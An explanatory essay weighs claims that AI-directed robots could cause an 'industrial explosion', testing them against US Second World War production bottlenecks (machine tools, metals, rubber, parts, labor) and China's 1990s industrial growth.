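# Could Robot Labor Make Industry Expand Faster Than It Ever Has?

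## What limits how fast industry can expand

Industry expands when a country adds factories, mines, power plants and machines, or gets more out of those it has. This is slow for a large country. Even when the United States in the Second World War and China in the 1990s expanded very fast by historical standards, their industrial output took more than four years to double. Since 2025 a few researchers have argued that robots directed by capable AI could expand industry much faster, because machines that do the work of people could build more such machines, which could then build more again. They call this feedback an industrial explosion. How fast it could run depends a great deal on whether a lack of workers is what slowed industry in the past.

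The case for a fast expansion starts from the fact that industry makes its own steel, lathes and generators but not its own workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) treats the supply of workers as the critical limit on physical production so far, and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, the first doublings of the robot population also take on the order of a year, and later ones perhaps only weeks or days. Binder expects a slow start, with the economy as a whole needing several years for its first doubling because few robots exist today.

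Skeptics doubt that labor has been the bottleneck. A new factory also needs materials, electricity and equipment, which others must produce first and deliver in the right order. If supplying these things was the limit, extra robots would mostly be idle. Proponents concede part of this. Forethought notes that a new factory currently takes one to two years to build, and that doubling the robot population in five months would require building factories in weeks, at a very large cost penalty and probably only with better technology. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts in which Binder develops his calculation, said many people seem to expect slow growth in chip production to be the obstacle, but thought a pretty fast expansion was likely anyway.

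### Doubling time, output and capacity

A quantity that grows at a steady continuous rate g per year is e^(gt) times its original size after t years. It doubles when gt reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so its doubling time is 0.69/g years. At a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, the doubling time is about 1.2 years. That rate increases the total by 82 percent over a full year, not 60 percent, because the growth compounds within the year. For an ordinary yearly growth rate r (0.82 for 82 percent), the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + r.

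Output is what the installed plant produces in a year, and capacity is what it could produce. The explanatory notes to the US Federal Reserve's monthly *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* define capacity as the most a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, after normal downtime and with enough inputs to run the equipment in place. By that definition, a factory with no staff still counts as capacity. The realistic work schedule is one for human workers, so a plant that robots ran day and night might produce more than its official capacity.

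American industry ran at an average of 79.5 percent of capacity between 1972 and 2024. Running every plant at full capacity would have given a one-time increase in output of about a quarter, and further growth would have required new plant or better methods. Factories have never stayed close to full capacity for long. According to the Federal Reserve, manufacturing has exceeded 90 percent of capacity only in wartime.

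The 1930s show that industrial output can grow much faster than capacity. In *Production, Sales, Work Started and Orders*, a table from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the index of US industrial output rises from 4.06 in 1932 to 7.78 in 1937, nearly doubling in five years during the Depression. But the index had already reached 7.53 in 1929, so most of the growth must have come from restarting idle plants, and the country could have achieved it while building hardly any new ones. The proposed industrial explosion is a claim about growth in capacity, because restarting idle plants can raise output only until they are all in use.

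### Why one product can outrun the economy

Output of a single product can grow many times over in a year by drawing resources from other uses, so its growth does not show how fast all of industry could expand. Suppose a product uses 1 percent of a country's workers, plant and materials. The country can make ten times as much of it by shifting another 9 percent from other uses. Output of everything else then falls by about 9 percent, and the national total stays the same.

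Much of the American war effort diverted existing factories in this way. The Federal Reserve's *Celebrating 100 Years of the Industrial Production Index* (2019) reports that the industry its statisticians listed as "auto and freight car" was turning out large numbers of planes and tanks. Diversion takes time too. According to the historian Tassava, the car companies did not fully convert to war work until 1942 and did not contribute substantially to aircraft production until 1943. During the war, Time magazine reported from Federal Reserve figures that war goods had reached about half of all US production. From there, diversion could at most about double the output of war goods, and only if the country stopped making everything else.

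This weakens one of Forethought's supporting arguments. The note cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods that have doubled about every two years, and takes them as precedent for fast robot doublings. Each of those industries was small next to the economy around it and could hire people, buy materials and order equipment from outside. They are decent evidence about how fast robot production might rise from near zero, but much poorer evidence about an economy made up mostly of robots and the factories that make them.

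An economy as a whole has fewer places to borrow from. It can restart idle plant, lengthen working hours, import, or divert goods from consumers to builders. Beyond that it has to build. National totals are therefore the fairer benchmark:

- **United States, 1939 to 1944:** FRED's index of industrial output rises from 7.55 to 16.49, a factor of 2.18, which is 16.9 percent a year and a doubling time of 4.4 years.
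- **China, 1990 to 2000:** industrial value added (the value of output minus purchased inputs) grew by a factor of 3.67 at constant prices, which is 13.9 percent a year and a doubling time of 5.3 years.

The Chinese figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Gross Domestic Product at Constant Prices* and cover the fastest ten years in its table, which runs from 1978 to 2006. Doubling every year for five years would multiply output by 32, whereas the United States multiplied its output by 2.2.

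Both benchmarks probably overstate how fast a country can expand industry by building new capacity. American output in 1939 was almost the same as in 1929, so the war boom began with a lot of slack, and capacity presumably grew more slowly than output did. Growth was also slowing before the war ended. Output rose 26 percent in 1941, the best year, but under 8 percent in 1944. Early in 1943, with the Federal Reserve's index 89 percent above its prewar level, Time reported that production experts hoped for perhaps another 10 percent by midsummer and thought that was about the limit. China's industry grew faster than the rest of its economy. The country's whole GDP grew by a factor of 2.7 over the same decade, doubling about every seven years.

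The growth measurements are uncertain. Moore (1944), in *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War*, explained that the Federal Reserve estimated the output of many finished goods by counting hours of work and adjusting for changes in output per hour, which made the estimates less reliable. Rawski, in *How fast has Chinese industry grown?*, asked whether China's statistical system had kept up with economic reform. He was writing about the growth figures of the 1980s, but the problem probably hadn't disappeared by 1990. An error of a few percentage points a year in either series would change the doubling time by about a year, so industry would still have taken much longer than a year to double.

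### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the one input that would raise output now if there were more of it. For example, a plant with machines for 100 units a year, steel for 80 and workers for 120 can make only 80 units. Steel is the binding constraint, so adding workers or machines would not raise output. Getting steel for another 40 units would raise output by only 20, because the machines can make only 100. Workers would become the constraint only if the plant then had both machines and steel for more than 120 units. Robots that do the workers' jobs would not raise output before that point, but they might be very valuable after it.

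Plants can vary how much output they get from a ton of material. A firm that is short of steel can waste less of it, redesign the product or put more work into each ton. Moore calculated that by 1942 the Federal Reserve's total index of industrial production was 68 percent above its 1939 level, while indexes based on materials had risen only about 35 percent. If every product needed a fixed amount of material, the two figures should have been close. Estimating output from hours worked may have created part of the gap, but part is probably real, since war production leaned toward elaborate goods that take a lot of work per ton.

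### Short-run and long-run labor constraints

A short-run labor constraint is a shortage of workers that limits output even though machines and materials are available. The example plant has no such constraint because it has more workers than it can use.

A long-run labor constraint is a limit on how many machines are worth building, set by the size of a workforce that can't be manufactured. Suppose the owner of the same plant solves the steel problem and considers buying machines for another 100 units. There are workers for only 120 units in all, so machines for 80 of the new 100 units would stand idle, and the owner buys machines for 20. If steel later runs short again, an inspector will find every machine staffed and correctly report that steel is the bottleneck. The report would not show that the size of the workforce had determined how many machines the owner bought.

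Labor can limit industrial growth in the long run even when it isn't the short-run bottleneck. Nobody builds machines that no one can staff, so a long-run labor shortage doesn't show up as idle machines. Records of wartime production held up by missing steel or machine tools are therefore good evidence against a short-run labor constraint but weak evidence against a long-run one.

Binder's argument is about the long run. He observes that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. He attributes this to a lack of workers for additional factories. That explanation is plausible, but the figure alone doesn't establish it. People also consume most of what they produce because they want it now, and they still would in an economy full of robots.

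Rich countries have kept growing without an unlimited supply of workers, largely by inventing machines and methods that need fewer people per unit. In the example, a machine that halves the staff needed per unit would let the workers who could make 120 units make 240. Labor is therefore a soft constraint in the long run. It ties growth to the pace of improvement in methods plus the growth of the workforce, both of which are slow. Binder likewise says that the standard result in economics, that growth at the technological frontier requires new ideas, assumes a workforce that cannot be manufactured.

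If robots removed the labor limit altogether, the next constraint, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, would be how fast physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) can reproduce itself. The gain from robots depends on how far away that next limit is. If the example plant had enough workers to make 120 units but could never get steel for more than 130, unlimited robots would add 10 units. If the steel supply could grow along with everything else, the gain would have no obvious end. The skeptics could therefore be right that labor rarely stopped a production line in the past but wrong about robots. Even if the proponents are right about the long-run limit, another limit just above it could keep the gain small.

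### Upstream labor

Upstream labor is the work that suppliers, and their own suppliers, have already done to produce a purchased input. The example plant has steel for only 80 units. Perhaps the mill could not get enough ore because the mine had too few miners, even though it had hoists and rail cars to spare. The plant's steel shortage would then come from a labor shortage at the mine. To raise the plant's output, a robot would have to work at the mine rather than at the plant.

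Moore found signs of this in American data for 1943 on production and employment in 14 basic industries. In 11 of them, output had peaked or its growth had slowed markedly, and in nine of those 11, employment had also passed its peak. Those nine included metal mining, lumber, ferrous metals and soft coal. A count of vacancies at aircraft plants and shipyards would not have shown these declines. Moore concluded that a substantial rise in the output of industrial materials was very unlikely unless employment stopped falling.

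The comparison does not prove that upstream labor was the limit, because falling output can also cause employment to fall. A sawmill that runs out of logs, for example, lays off workers. Moore also warned that his two sets of figures did not cover quite the same firms and that longer hours had made up for some of the missing workers. Proof would require evidence that the mines and mills had equipment standing idle because they lacked people to run it.

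Not every materials shortage is caused by a shortage of labor. The same wartime *Time* report said steelmakers were worried about scrap metal, which they melt down along with new iron. Collections by small junk dealers had dropped sharply. The dealers had already emptied their usual sources, and the government's price ceilings gave them little reason to look for new ones. More people searching would have helped somewhat, and a higher price might have helped more, but neither would have refilled the sources already emptied.

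## Materials, machine tools and plants in American war production, 1940 to 1943

American munitions output grew from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices, according to *War Production in 1944* (1945) by the War Production Board, which directed the country's war industries. From 1941 to 1943, steel output rose by only about 7 percent and refined copper output by about 8 percent. Since munitions output grew nearly sevenfold, much of the metal for it must have come from other uses.

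Shortages of things other than labor held up this growth. Machine tools and factory space ran short first, then metals and rubber, and then parts such as valves and electric motors.

### Machine tools and factory space

Machine tools are the lathes, grinders, boring mills and other machines that cut metal parts to shape. Aircraft and tank factories needed them, as did the firms that built them. The rush for machine tools began before the United States entered the war. Around the beginning of 1940, Time reported that American aircraft makers had $750 million of unfilled orders and expected another $1 billion from the Allies. It guessed that close to half of all new machine tools were being exported, compared with 20 to 25 percent in normal times. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, wrote in a memoir quoted by Rosenblatt that the shortage had roused Roosevelt himself by the end of April 1941.

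Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out the priorities for machine tools. He found that officials wanted new plants but generally did not know that the buildings would be worthless without tools. According to the magazine's history, toolmakers built more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than between 1900 and 1940, so their average yearly output was at least roughly ten times the earlier average.

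Machine-tool output peaked in 1942, while munitions output was still climbing steeply. A factory buys most of its tools once and uses them for years, so orders fall once the new factories are equipped. After the war the government sold 300,000 surplus tools at 15 cents on the dollar, and tool production slumped for five years, according to Time's *The Key to Rearmament*. In an economy that kept doubling, toolmakers would instead have to keep growing as fast as everything else.

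A lack of workers may still have been part of the problem, but at the toolmakers rather than at the factories waiting for tools. *Production Goes to War* describes the many slow hours that designers, engineers and craftsmen put into machine tools before factories can use them to make parts quickly. More skilled machinists at the toolmakers would probably have shortened the wait. More workers in general might not have, because five million Americans were unemployed in 1941. Poor distribution made the shortage of tools worse. *Publisher Page August 1942* (1942), from the used-machinery trade paper Surplus Record, complained that some firms were holding back critical tools while war contractors searched for them, though the paper had an interest in getting such tools onto the market.

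The government dealt with the lack of factory space mainly by paying for new plants. Total spending on new facilities rose from $16.7 billion in 1941 to a peak of $21.8 billion in 1942, then fell to $15.0 billion in 1943. The federal part rose from $5.1 billion in 1941 to $14.0 billion in 1942. Munitions output began to level off in 1943, a year after spending on plants peaked.

In *The Paradox of Planning*, Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) argue that this delay may have been just the time it takes to build. Using monthly data, they found that growth in most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. By that measure, the country took about two years to go from full commitment to near-maximum output, and it had already spent heavily on plants in 1941.

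### Steel and copper

In 1939 a board of businessmen advised Roosevelt that the country would not need more steel or aluminum capacity in any conflict. Their advice soon proved wrong for aluminum, but it was less clearly wrong for steel. Steel mills made about 67 million tons of ingots in 1940, 83 million in 1941 and 89 million in 1943. Most of the increase came before the United States was at war, and restarting idle furnaces probably accounted for a good part of it.

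The worst steel shortage was in plate, the thick flat steel used for ships' hulls and tanks. In July 1942 the government had to cut back its shipbuilding program because it lacked plate, glass, valves, turbines and engines. Steelmakers responded partly by rolling plate on strip mills, which could otherwise make thinner sheet. The War Production Board later described moving some of this capacity back to sheet when ship orders fell in late 1944.

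Some of the shortage also arose because steel was in the wrong place. *Full Tide of War*, the third part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history *The United States at War* (1946), describes shipyards that held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

By the beginning of 1944 the steel industry had completed several new facilities, and the Board decided not to start them up. Steel output in 1944 was a third higher than in 1940. At that pace it would have taken nearly ten years to double. But that pace doesn't measure how fast steelmaking could have grown, because by the end the mills had more capacity than orders.

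Copper went into ammunition, wiring and radio equipment. Refined output rose from 1.30 million short tons in 1941 to 1.40 million in 1942 and did not rise again in 1943. From 1942 the government paid mines a premium for copper above a set quota so that they could afford to work poorer ores. Imports added to the supply, and scrap made up about 45 percent of it in 1944. The shortage eased from late 1943, largely because the Army needed less small-arms ammunition. Copper is the metal for which more workers would most likely have helped, because falling employment at the mines contributed to lower output in 1944.

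### The feasibility dispute

Shortages in 1942 arose partly because the military had ordered so much. In January the Board totaled the services' programs for the year at about $60 billion, but it estimated that the economy could produce only about $40 billion.

*Full Tide of War* explains how ordering too much can reduce output. A contractor with a large order hires workers and orders steel, bearings and machinery. Its suppliers get more orders than they can fill, so they start expanding too and order machinery of their own. Toolmakers and mines then also get more orders than they can fill. Factories under construction use up steel and tools that finished factories need, and eventually nearly every plant is missing something. The same could happen in any very fast expansion, whether people or robots do the work.

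Simon Kuznets, an economist known for measuring national income, led research for the Board's Planning Committee, which Robert Nathan chaired. Kuznets may have been the first to identify the problem, in a memo of March 1942. That autumn the practical question was whether the country could equip a decisive invasion of Europe in 1943. Nathan assigned the question to Kuznets, according to a Hoover Institution review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a book about these economists.

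Their challenge to the military rested on estimates of national product and the labor force, according to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001). In outline, this kind of analysis calculates the most that could go to the war by estimating what the whole economy could produce with everyone at work and subtracting what civilians need.

On October 6, 1942, Nathan presented the Planning Committee's report. The committee judged the programs for 1943, which totaled $115 billion, to be impossible. *Full Tide of War* puts the excess at about $45 billion, which implies a limit of around $70 billion. The country produced about $65 billion of munitions and war construction in 1943. The planned and actual totals may not cover quite the same things, but the military's figure was clearly far too high.

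Army Chief of Staff General Marshall, Undersecretary of War Patterson and Army supply chief General Somervell all wanted a 1943 invasion to go ahead. Marshall later changed his mind, very reluctantly. The Army also cut its 1942 supply target from $62 billion in February to $38 billion at the end of May and $31 billion by November, about what industry delivered.

The Board accepted that high targets can push people to produce more, but argued that impossible ones unbalanced production. Manufacturers ran ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on the hard ones needed to complete the same weapons. Output in 1942 was 10 percent above the economists' estimated maximum, but the military's program was still more than a third above what the country made.

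The economy-wide limit was calculated partly from the number of available workers, so it was partly a labor limit. The factories of 1942 were short of metals and parts, but even with enough of both, total output could not have gone far past what the workforce allowed. Robots could have raised that limit, but only after someone had built the machines and plants for them to use.

### From priorities to the Controlled Materials Plan

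The government first tried to manage shortages by ranking orders. A factory had to complete an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2. Officials had a strong incentive to give their own orders the top rating, and contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers. Soon so many orders were rated A-1 that the rating was little more than permission to look for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added ratings above A-1.

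Adding grades could not solve the problem, because a rating put an order ahead of others but did not limit the total quantity ordered. According to HistoryNet, the services often signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, and manufacturers exaggerated their needs to get a larger share. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down briefly when materials stopped arriving.

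The Board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors in October 1942. Each plant reported its orders and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each material the plant could buy. The reports exposed large excess inventories, but the Board had too few staff to make so many decisions.

In November the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, the work of Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had become one of its vice chairmen. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Almost every weapon needed at least one of them, so limiting these metals would also limit demand for other materials and for workers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff set out the steps:

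1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships), told the Board how much of each metal its programs required.
2. The Board compared the requests with the supply it expected.
3. The Board's Requirements Committee divided the supply among the agencies.
4. Each agency cut its programs to fit its share.
5. The agency divided the share among its main contractors and gave each one an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
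6. Contractors passed allotment numbers to their subcontractors along with their orders, until the numbers reached the mills that supplied the metal.
7. The mills reported their shipments to the Board.

Some manufacturers sold standard products to many buyers, so no single agency could sponsor them. They applied directly to the War Production Board, which listed their goods in its *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). The plan was partly operating from April 1, 1943, and fully operating from July 1. By August it covered fourteen claimant agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

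Under the plan, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel for the fourth quarter of 1943, but the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, apparently to keep pressure on the mills, and the agencies passed on only 15.9 million to their main contractors.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff make a strong case that the plan came too late to have rescued war production, though many historians credit it with doing so. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. They also point out that agencies never passed on some of their allotments, which would have been valuable if steel had still been very scarce. In their view, profits drew firms and workers into war production, much as gold drew people to California in 1849. They note that the historian Paul Koistinen considers the plan very important as part of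 a larger set of controls.

The timing is good evidence that the plan did not cause the production surge. It is weaker evidence that the program cuts of autumn 1942 did not contribute, because they came early enough to have an effect. The plan was designed to enforce such cuts.

Controls on metals did not end the shortages of parts. By the winter of 1942–43, valves, motors, pumps, bearings and heat exchangers were scarcer than metals for many programs. A manufacturer with too many top-priority orders had to fill them by date, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship a year from launch while the Army waited for equipment it needed urgently.

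The Board was already scheduling production and deliveries of a few scarce items, such as compressors and jewel bearings. In February 1943 it extended this control to many more parts under a single order, and it could move orders from overloaded plants to plants with spare capacity. In June it added a scheme that traced each part to the weapon it was for, but the paperwork made the scheme unworkable, and the Board had to simplify it in February 1944. Parts had been a serious problem for at least half of 1943, but the Board considered them under control by 1944.

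### Aluminum and synthetic rubber

Aluminum, the main metal in aircraft, was the War Production Board's greatest materials worry early in the war. Output in 1943 was about six times that of 1939, doubling roughly every year and a half. The Board gives the 1943 peak as 1.8 billion pounds in its text and 2.4 billion in its data. The higher figure probably includes metal recovered from scrap.

Alcoa, the dominant aluminum producer, drew criticism for expanding too slowly up to 1941. It then built new plants for the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, under contracts that offered substantial profits with little risk. Reynolds entered the business with a federal loan. By late 1943 the aluminum shortage had turned into a surplus, and about half of the country's ingot capacity closed during 1944.

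Aluminum smelters also needed new electric power, because they use a strong electric current to separate the metal from its ore. They used roughly 10 kilowatt-hours per pound at the time, so an extra 1.5 billion pounds a year would have taken about 15 billion kilowatt-hours, the output of about 1,700 megawatts of generating plant running continuously. Some of the power came from the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams on the Columbia River, which the federal government had begun building in the 1930s. Counting from 1940 therefore makes the expansion look faster than it was, because part of the slowest construction was already done or well under way.

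The synthetic rubber industry had no such head start. Japan's entry into the war cut off more than 90 percent of American imports of natural rubber. In July 1942 the country had 578,000 tons in stock and expected to import another 53,000 by January 1944. Military and other essential needs over those 18 months came to 842,000 tons, even with none for private car tires. That left a shortfall of 211,000 tons, and American plants made only 22,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1942.

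By September 1942 the government was already building plants to make 800,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. That month a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch recommended raising the target to 1.1 million tons and rationing gasoline to reduce tire wear. It also found that quarrels between agencies had delayed plants for butadiene, a main ingredient, and that nobody had obtained the information on making synthetic rubber that the Soviets had offered. In response, Roosevelt put one official, the railroad president William Jeffers, in charge of the program.

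Jeffers still had to compete for parts, because rubber plants used the same kinds of valves, pumps and heat exchangers as escort ships and aviation gasoline plants. He got 43.6 percent of what he wanted, according to Time's *Struggle for Power*. The $600 million rubber program fell short of the parts it wanted even though it had strong political support and was small next to the $21.8 billion that the country spent on facilities in 1942 alone.

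Synthetic rubber output reached 232,000 tons in 1943, less than half of the 516,000 tons scheduled but slightly more than the shortfall it had to cover. In 1944 it was 753,000 tons, 90 times the 1941 output, having doubled about every five and a half months from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put the time needed to build the industry at four years, even with heavy government funding. Most of that time went into agreeing on a program, making equipment and building plants. More workers could have helped build the equipment, but they could not have made synthetic rubber until the plants were built.

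### Idle capacity and converted plants

Converting factories gave quick results where the military product resembled the civilian one. In January 1942 American plants were still set up to make cars, appliances and toys. Later that year Time reported that the country had made no new civilian cars, refrigerators, washing machines or radios in 1942.

Car plants could make military trucks on their existing lines. Output of combat and motor vehicles reached $4.9 billion in 1942, three-quarters of its 1943 peak. Aircraft needed new plants or much more extensive conversion, and output in 1942 was $6.3 billion, only 38 percent of its 1944 peak. The car companies' contribution to aircraft production also came late.

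Slightly more than half of the increase in war output from 1941 to 1943 came from making less of other things. In the national accounts, measured in 1939 prices, war output rose from $10 billion to $53 billion, while all other output fell from $101 billion to $79 billion. Total output grew by $21 billion, or 19 percent, over the two years.

Consumer purchases accounted for only about $3 billion of the $22 billion cut, mostly in durable goods such as cars. The rest presumably came from private building and equipment and from ordinary government spending. A country trying to double its industry could not free up resources by cutting building and equipment in the same way, because it would need more of both.

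Even the 19 percent overstates the growth in the economy's capacity to produce. Unemployment fell from 5.0 million in 1941 to 1.0 million in 1943 as people went to work in plants that could have used them earlier. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew faster in months when more unemployed workers had been available the month before, which they interpret as the economy using up its slack. The new smelters, rubber plants, shipyards and aircraft factories did add capacity, but in the industries that the war required.

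The table lists the main constraints roughly in the order they took effect. The dates are approximate, and the last column is a judgment based on the evidence above.

| Constraint | When it was serious | What ended it | Would more workers at that point have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 1940 to 1942 | Much higher output, then fewer orders once factories had their tools | Not at the factories waiting for tools; skilled machinists at the toolmakers probably would have |
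| Factory space | 1940 to 1942 | Federal money for new plants, and conversion of existing ones | Somewhat, but plants finished sooner would still have needed tools |
| Steel, especially plate | 1942 to mid-1943 | Strip mills rolling plate, smaller military programs and better distribution | Probably little |
| Copper | 1942 to late 1943 | Premium prices, imports, scrap and smaller ammunition orders | Probably yes, at the mines |
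| Aluminum | 1941 to late 1943 | New smelters and electric power | Little at the smelters; some in building plants and power stations |
| Rubber | 1942 to 1944 | Rationing and new synthetic rubber plants | Little until the plants had their equipment |
| Valves, motors and other parts | Late 1942 to late 1943 | Scheduling, more capacity and fewer excess orders | Possibly, at parts makers with machines to spare |

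## Workers, hours and productivity in American war production

The United States had a large reserve of potential workers when the arms boom began. About 9 million people were unemployed in July 1940, according to *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the war economy. By September 1943 unemployment had fallen to 780,000, about as low as it can go while people move between jobs.

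Another 7 million or so entered the labor market over those three years. The number of women working or looking for work rose from 13.8 million to 18.7 million. In plants that built airframes (aircraft without their engines), women made up about 5 percent of the workforce in January 1942 and 40 percent in August 1944, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944). The average factory week grew from 37.3 hours in May 1940 to 45.3 hours in May 1943, which gave employers 21 percent more hours from each worker. Large numbers of workers also moved from farms and small towns to the war plants.

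The fall in unemployment and the new entrants together supplied roughly 15 million people to industry and the armed forces. These sources ran out at about the same time. The number of women in the labor force stopped rising in July 1943. Employers and officials thought longer hours would make workers less efficient, and door-to-door recruiters found almost nobody. The armed forces were still taking about 400,000 men a month, so the civilian workforce began to shrink.

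According to *Allocating Labor Supply*, materials and plant were the main limits on production until the fall of 1943, when labor became the ultimate limit. Some economists date full employment to as early as 1941, but the later date is more useful for explaining what limited production, because women entering the workforce and longer hours kept adding labor for another two years.

### Aircraft plants on the West Coast

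Worker shortages were worst where the government had crowded factories together. In 1940 the West Coast had 60 percent of the country's airframe workers. By 1943 new plants elsewhere had cut that share to 33 percent, but the coast's shipyards and aircraft plants were still competing for the same people.

Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle had employed a total of 250,000 people since June 1940, yet it had only 39,000 workers in June 1943. It paid beginners 67.5 cents an hour, while the shipyards paid 95 cents. Time's *Crisis Ahead* reported that Boeing needed 9,000 more workers at once, but Fairchild and Grossman (1959), in *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, give 2,300 at once and another 8,500 within three months.

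The War Manpower Commission, the agency in charge of civilian labor, blamed Boeing's treatment of its workers and argued that new recruits would only leave. The Army blamed the Commission for not finding enough recruits, and in August 1943 it sent two officers to Seattle with authority to bypass the usual channels. They got the starting wage raised to 82.5 cents, found furniture for workers' housing that stood empty, and arranged better buses and child care. The Army also freed about 2,000 workers by ending sixteen other contracts in the area.

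Boeing built more planes in November than in any earlier month, although it missed its original target. In the four weeks to October 2, only half the workers the Commission had promised arrived. Keeping trained workers may therefore have mattered as much as finding new ones. Robots would have avoided much of this problem because they would not have quit over pay or housing.

On September 4, 1943, James Byrnes, head of the Office of War Mobilization, announced a program for Seattle, Portland, San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. In each area, one committee ranked war products by urgency. A second committee ranked plants by their need for workers and limited how many each could employ. Employment offices then sent job seekers to the highest-ranked plants first. The committees were also supposed to keep new contracts out of areas that lacked the workers to fill them.

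The program had weak results. War workers needed a certificate to change jobs, but in November officials refused only 2.3 percent of requests in San Francisco, 4.6 percent in San Diego and 8.3 percent in Los Angeles. The committees turned down almost no contracts, and after a seasonal dip, workers were leaving their jobs as often as before. The program's most important effect was probably that military buyers in Washington began to place more of their future contracts in other regions.

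The labor shortage did reduce production somewhat. Time's *The Buffalo Plan* reported that the shortage had already forced officials to lower their goals for aircraft output. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson also said it was reducing output, according to *More Planes and Still More Planes*, a September 1943 newspaper report. Patterson had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was arguing for a law to compel people to do war work.

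But the goals themselves were unrealistic. The military had scheduled 107,000 planes for 1943. The War Production Board had lowered its working schedule to 95,000 by June, and that summer 80,000 looked like the most industry would deliver. Colonel William Volandt, who dealt with labor problems for the Army Air Forces, suspected that people were asking for more planes and workers than they needed in the hope of getting enough.

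Forecasts of how many workers industry would need were even further off. In July 1943 officials estimated that munitions industries would need another 1.7 million workers by January. Employment peaked in November at only 300,000 above the July level, and by January it had fallen back to that level. Munitions output still rose by about a fifth between June and November. *Allocating Labor Supply* attributes the error partly to later contract cuts and partly to employers who overstated their needs. Employers had also been hoarding workers, and output per hour rose once they put these workers to use. Some plants were short of workers in 1943, but the national shortage was much smaller than officials believed.

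### Foundries, logging and the draft

American foundries and forges, which shaped hot metal into parts for other factories, could not keep enough workers because the work was hard and the pay was low. Lumber camps and textile mills had the same trouble. By the end of 1944, about 1,900 workers from the British West Indies had jobs in foundries and forges.

In the second half of 1944 the Army agreed to release 2,000 soldiers to foundries, forges and tire plants. Employers had to request former employees by name and often lacked the records to do so. At first the Army could supply only 787 tire workers and fewer than 200 foundry workers. In December it began giving soldiers 90-day furloughs, during which they drew both military and civilian pay. By the end of the month about 4,700 had gone to these industries and to makers of heavy ammunition and cotton duck, a strong canvas.

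The draft had helped create such shortages. It hit aircraft makers especially hard because their workers were young. The average man at North American Aviation was 24. Congress protected farm workers, and by September 1943 draft boards had deferred 2.1 million of them because of their jobs, compared with 1.5 million workers in all other industries. Deferments for industrial workers passed 5 million only in 1944, when war production was already starting to fall.

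Historians disagree about how serious the labor shortages were in 1944. Fairchild and Grossman describe local shortages that threatened throughout the year to become nationwide. The Bureau of the Budget's historians thought labor was no longer a major problem after the spring, apart from a brief scare that winter. Fairchild and Grossman write mainly from the viewpoint of Patterson's office, which may explain some of the difference. In three years the Army released only 16,000 to 17,000 soldiers to work in industry, compared with a civilian workforce of tens of millions, which fits the Bureau's view better. Even so, a shortage of a few thousand workers can matter a great deal at foundries whose castings many factories need.

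### Soldiers in the copper mines

Copper is the best-documented case of a materials shortage caused partly by a labor shortage. In the first five months of 1942 the Anaconda company's mine at Butte, Montana, lost 1,000 men to other jobs and could replace only 400, according to Time's *Copper trouble at the mine*. Some mines in Utah were short of up to 40 percent of their workers, and in June some shafts produced only half their usual tonnage. A smelter at Midvale was running short of ore.

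These figures came from a miners' union campaigning for higher pay, but the chairman of the War Production Board agreed that better-paid war work was drawing miners away. Copper miners earned 87.5 cents an hour, and Time's *How to Get Copper Miners* described a consensus in Washington that this was too little to compete for workers. The government controlled wages, so mines could not simply offer more.

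That fall the War Production Board closed gold mines to free miners for more useful metals. Within about a month the Army had also released some 4,300 soldiers, who took jobs with companies mining copper, zinc and similar metals. About a third of them soon left for better jobs.

By June 1943 the copper mines were as short of workers as they had been a year earlier. Patterson argued that the first release of soldiers had weakened the Army without noticeably raising production, but he reluctantly agreed to a second release of 4,544 men. The releases were due to start around August 12, according to a Utah newspaper report, *Army Decides To Release 4500 Soldiers To Mines*. Some of the men had little relevant experience, including one who had worked with metal only as a jeweler.

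Refined copper output did not rise in 1943. Most of the soldiers probably replaced miners who were leaving, and output might have fallen without them. The half-worked shafts in Utah are fairly direct evidence that a shortage of upstream labor limited production.

A larger national workforce might not have solved the problem, since many of the added workers would also have preferred the shipyards. Robots would not have left the mines for better pay, but their owners might have moved them to wherever they earned the most. The mines would have been sure of enough labor only if there had been enough robots for the shipyards too.

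### How far output per worker could rise

Once the reserve of workers was gone, further growth had to come mostly from producing more per hour. Aircraft makers had a lot of room to improve because they had built planes largely by hand until 1940, according to the Army Air Forces history *Expansion of Aircraft Production*. During the war they adopted methods from car factories, including interchangeable parts and machines arranged in the order of the work.

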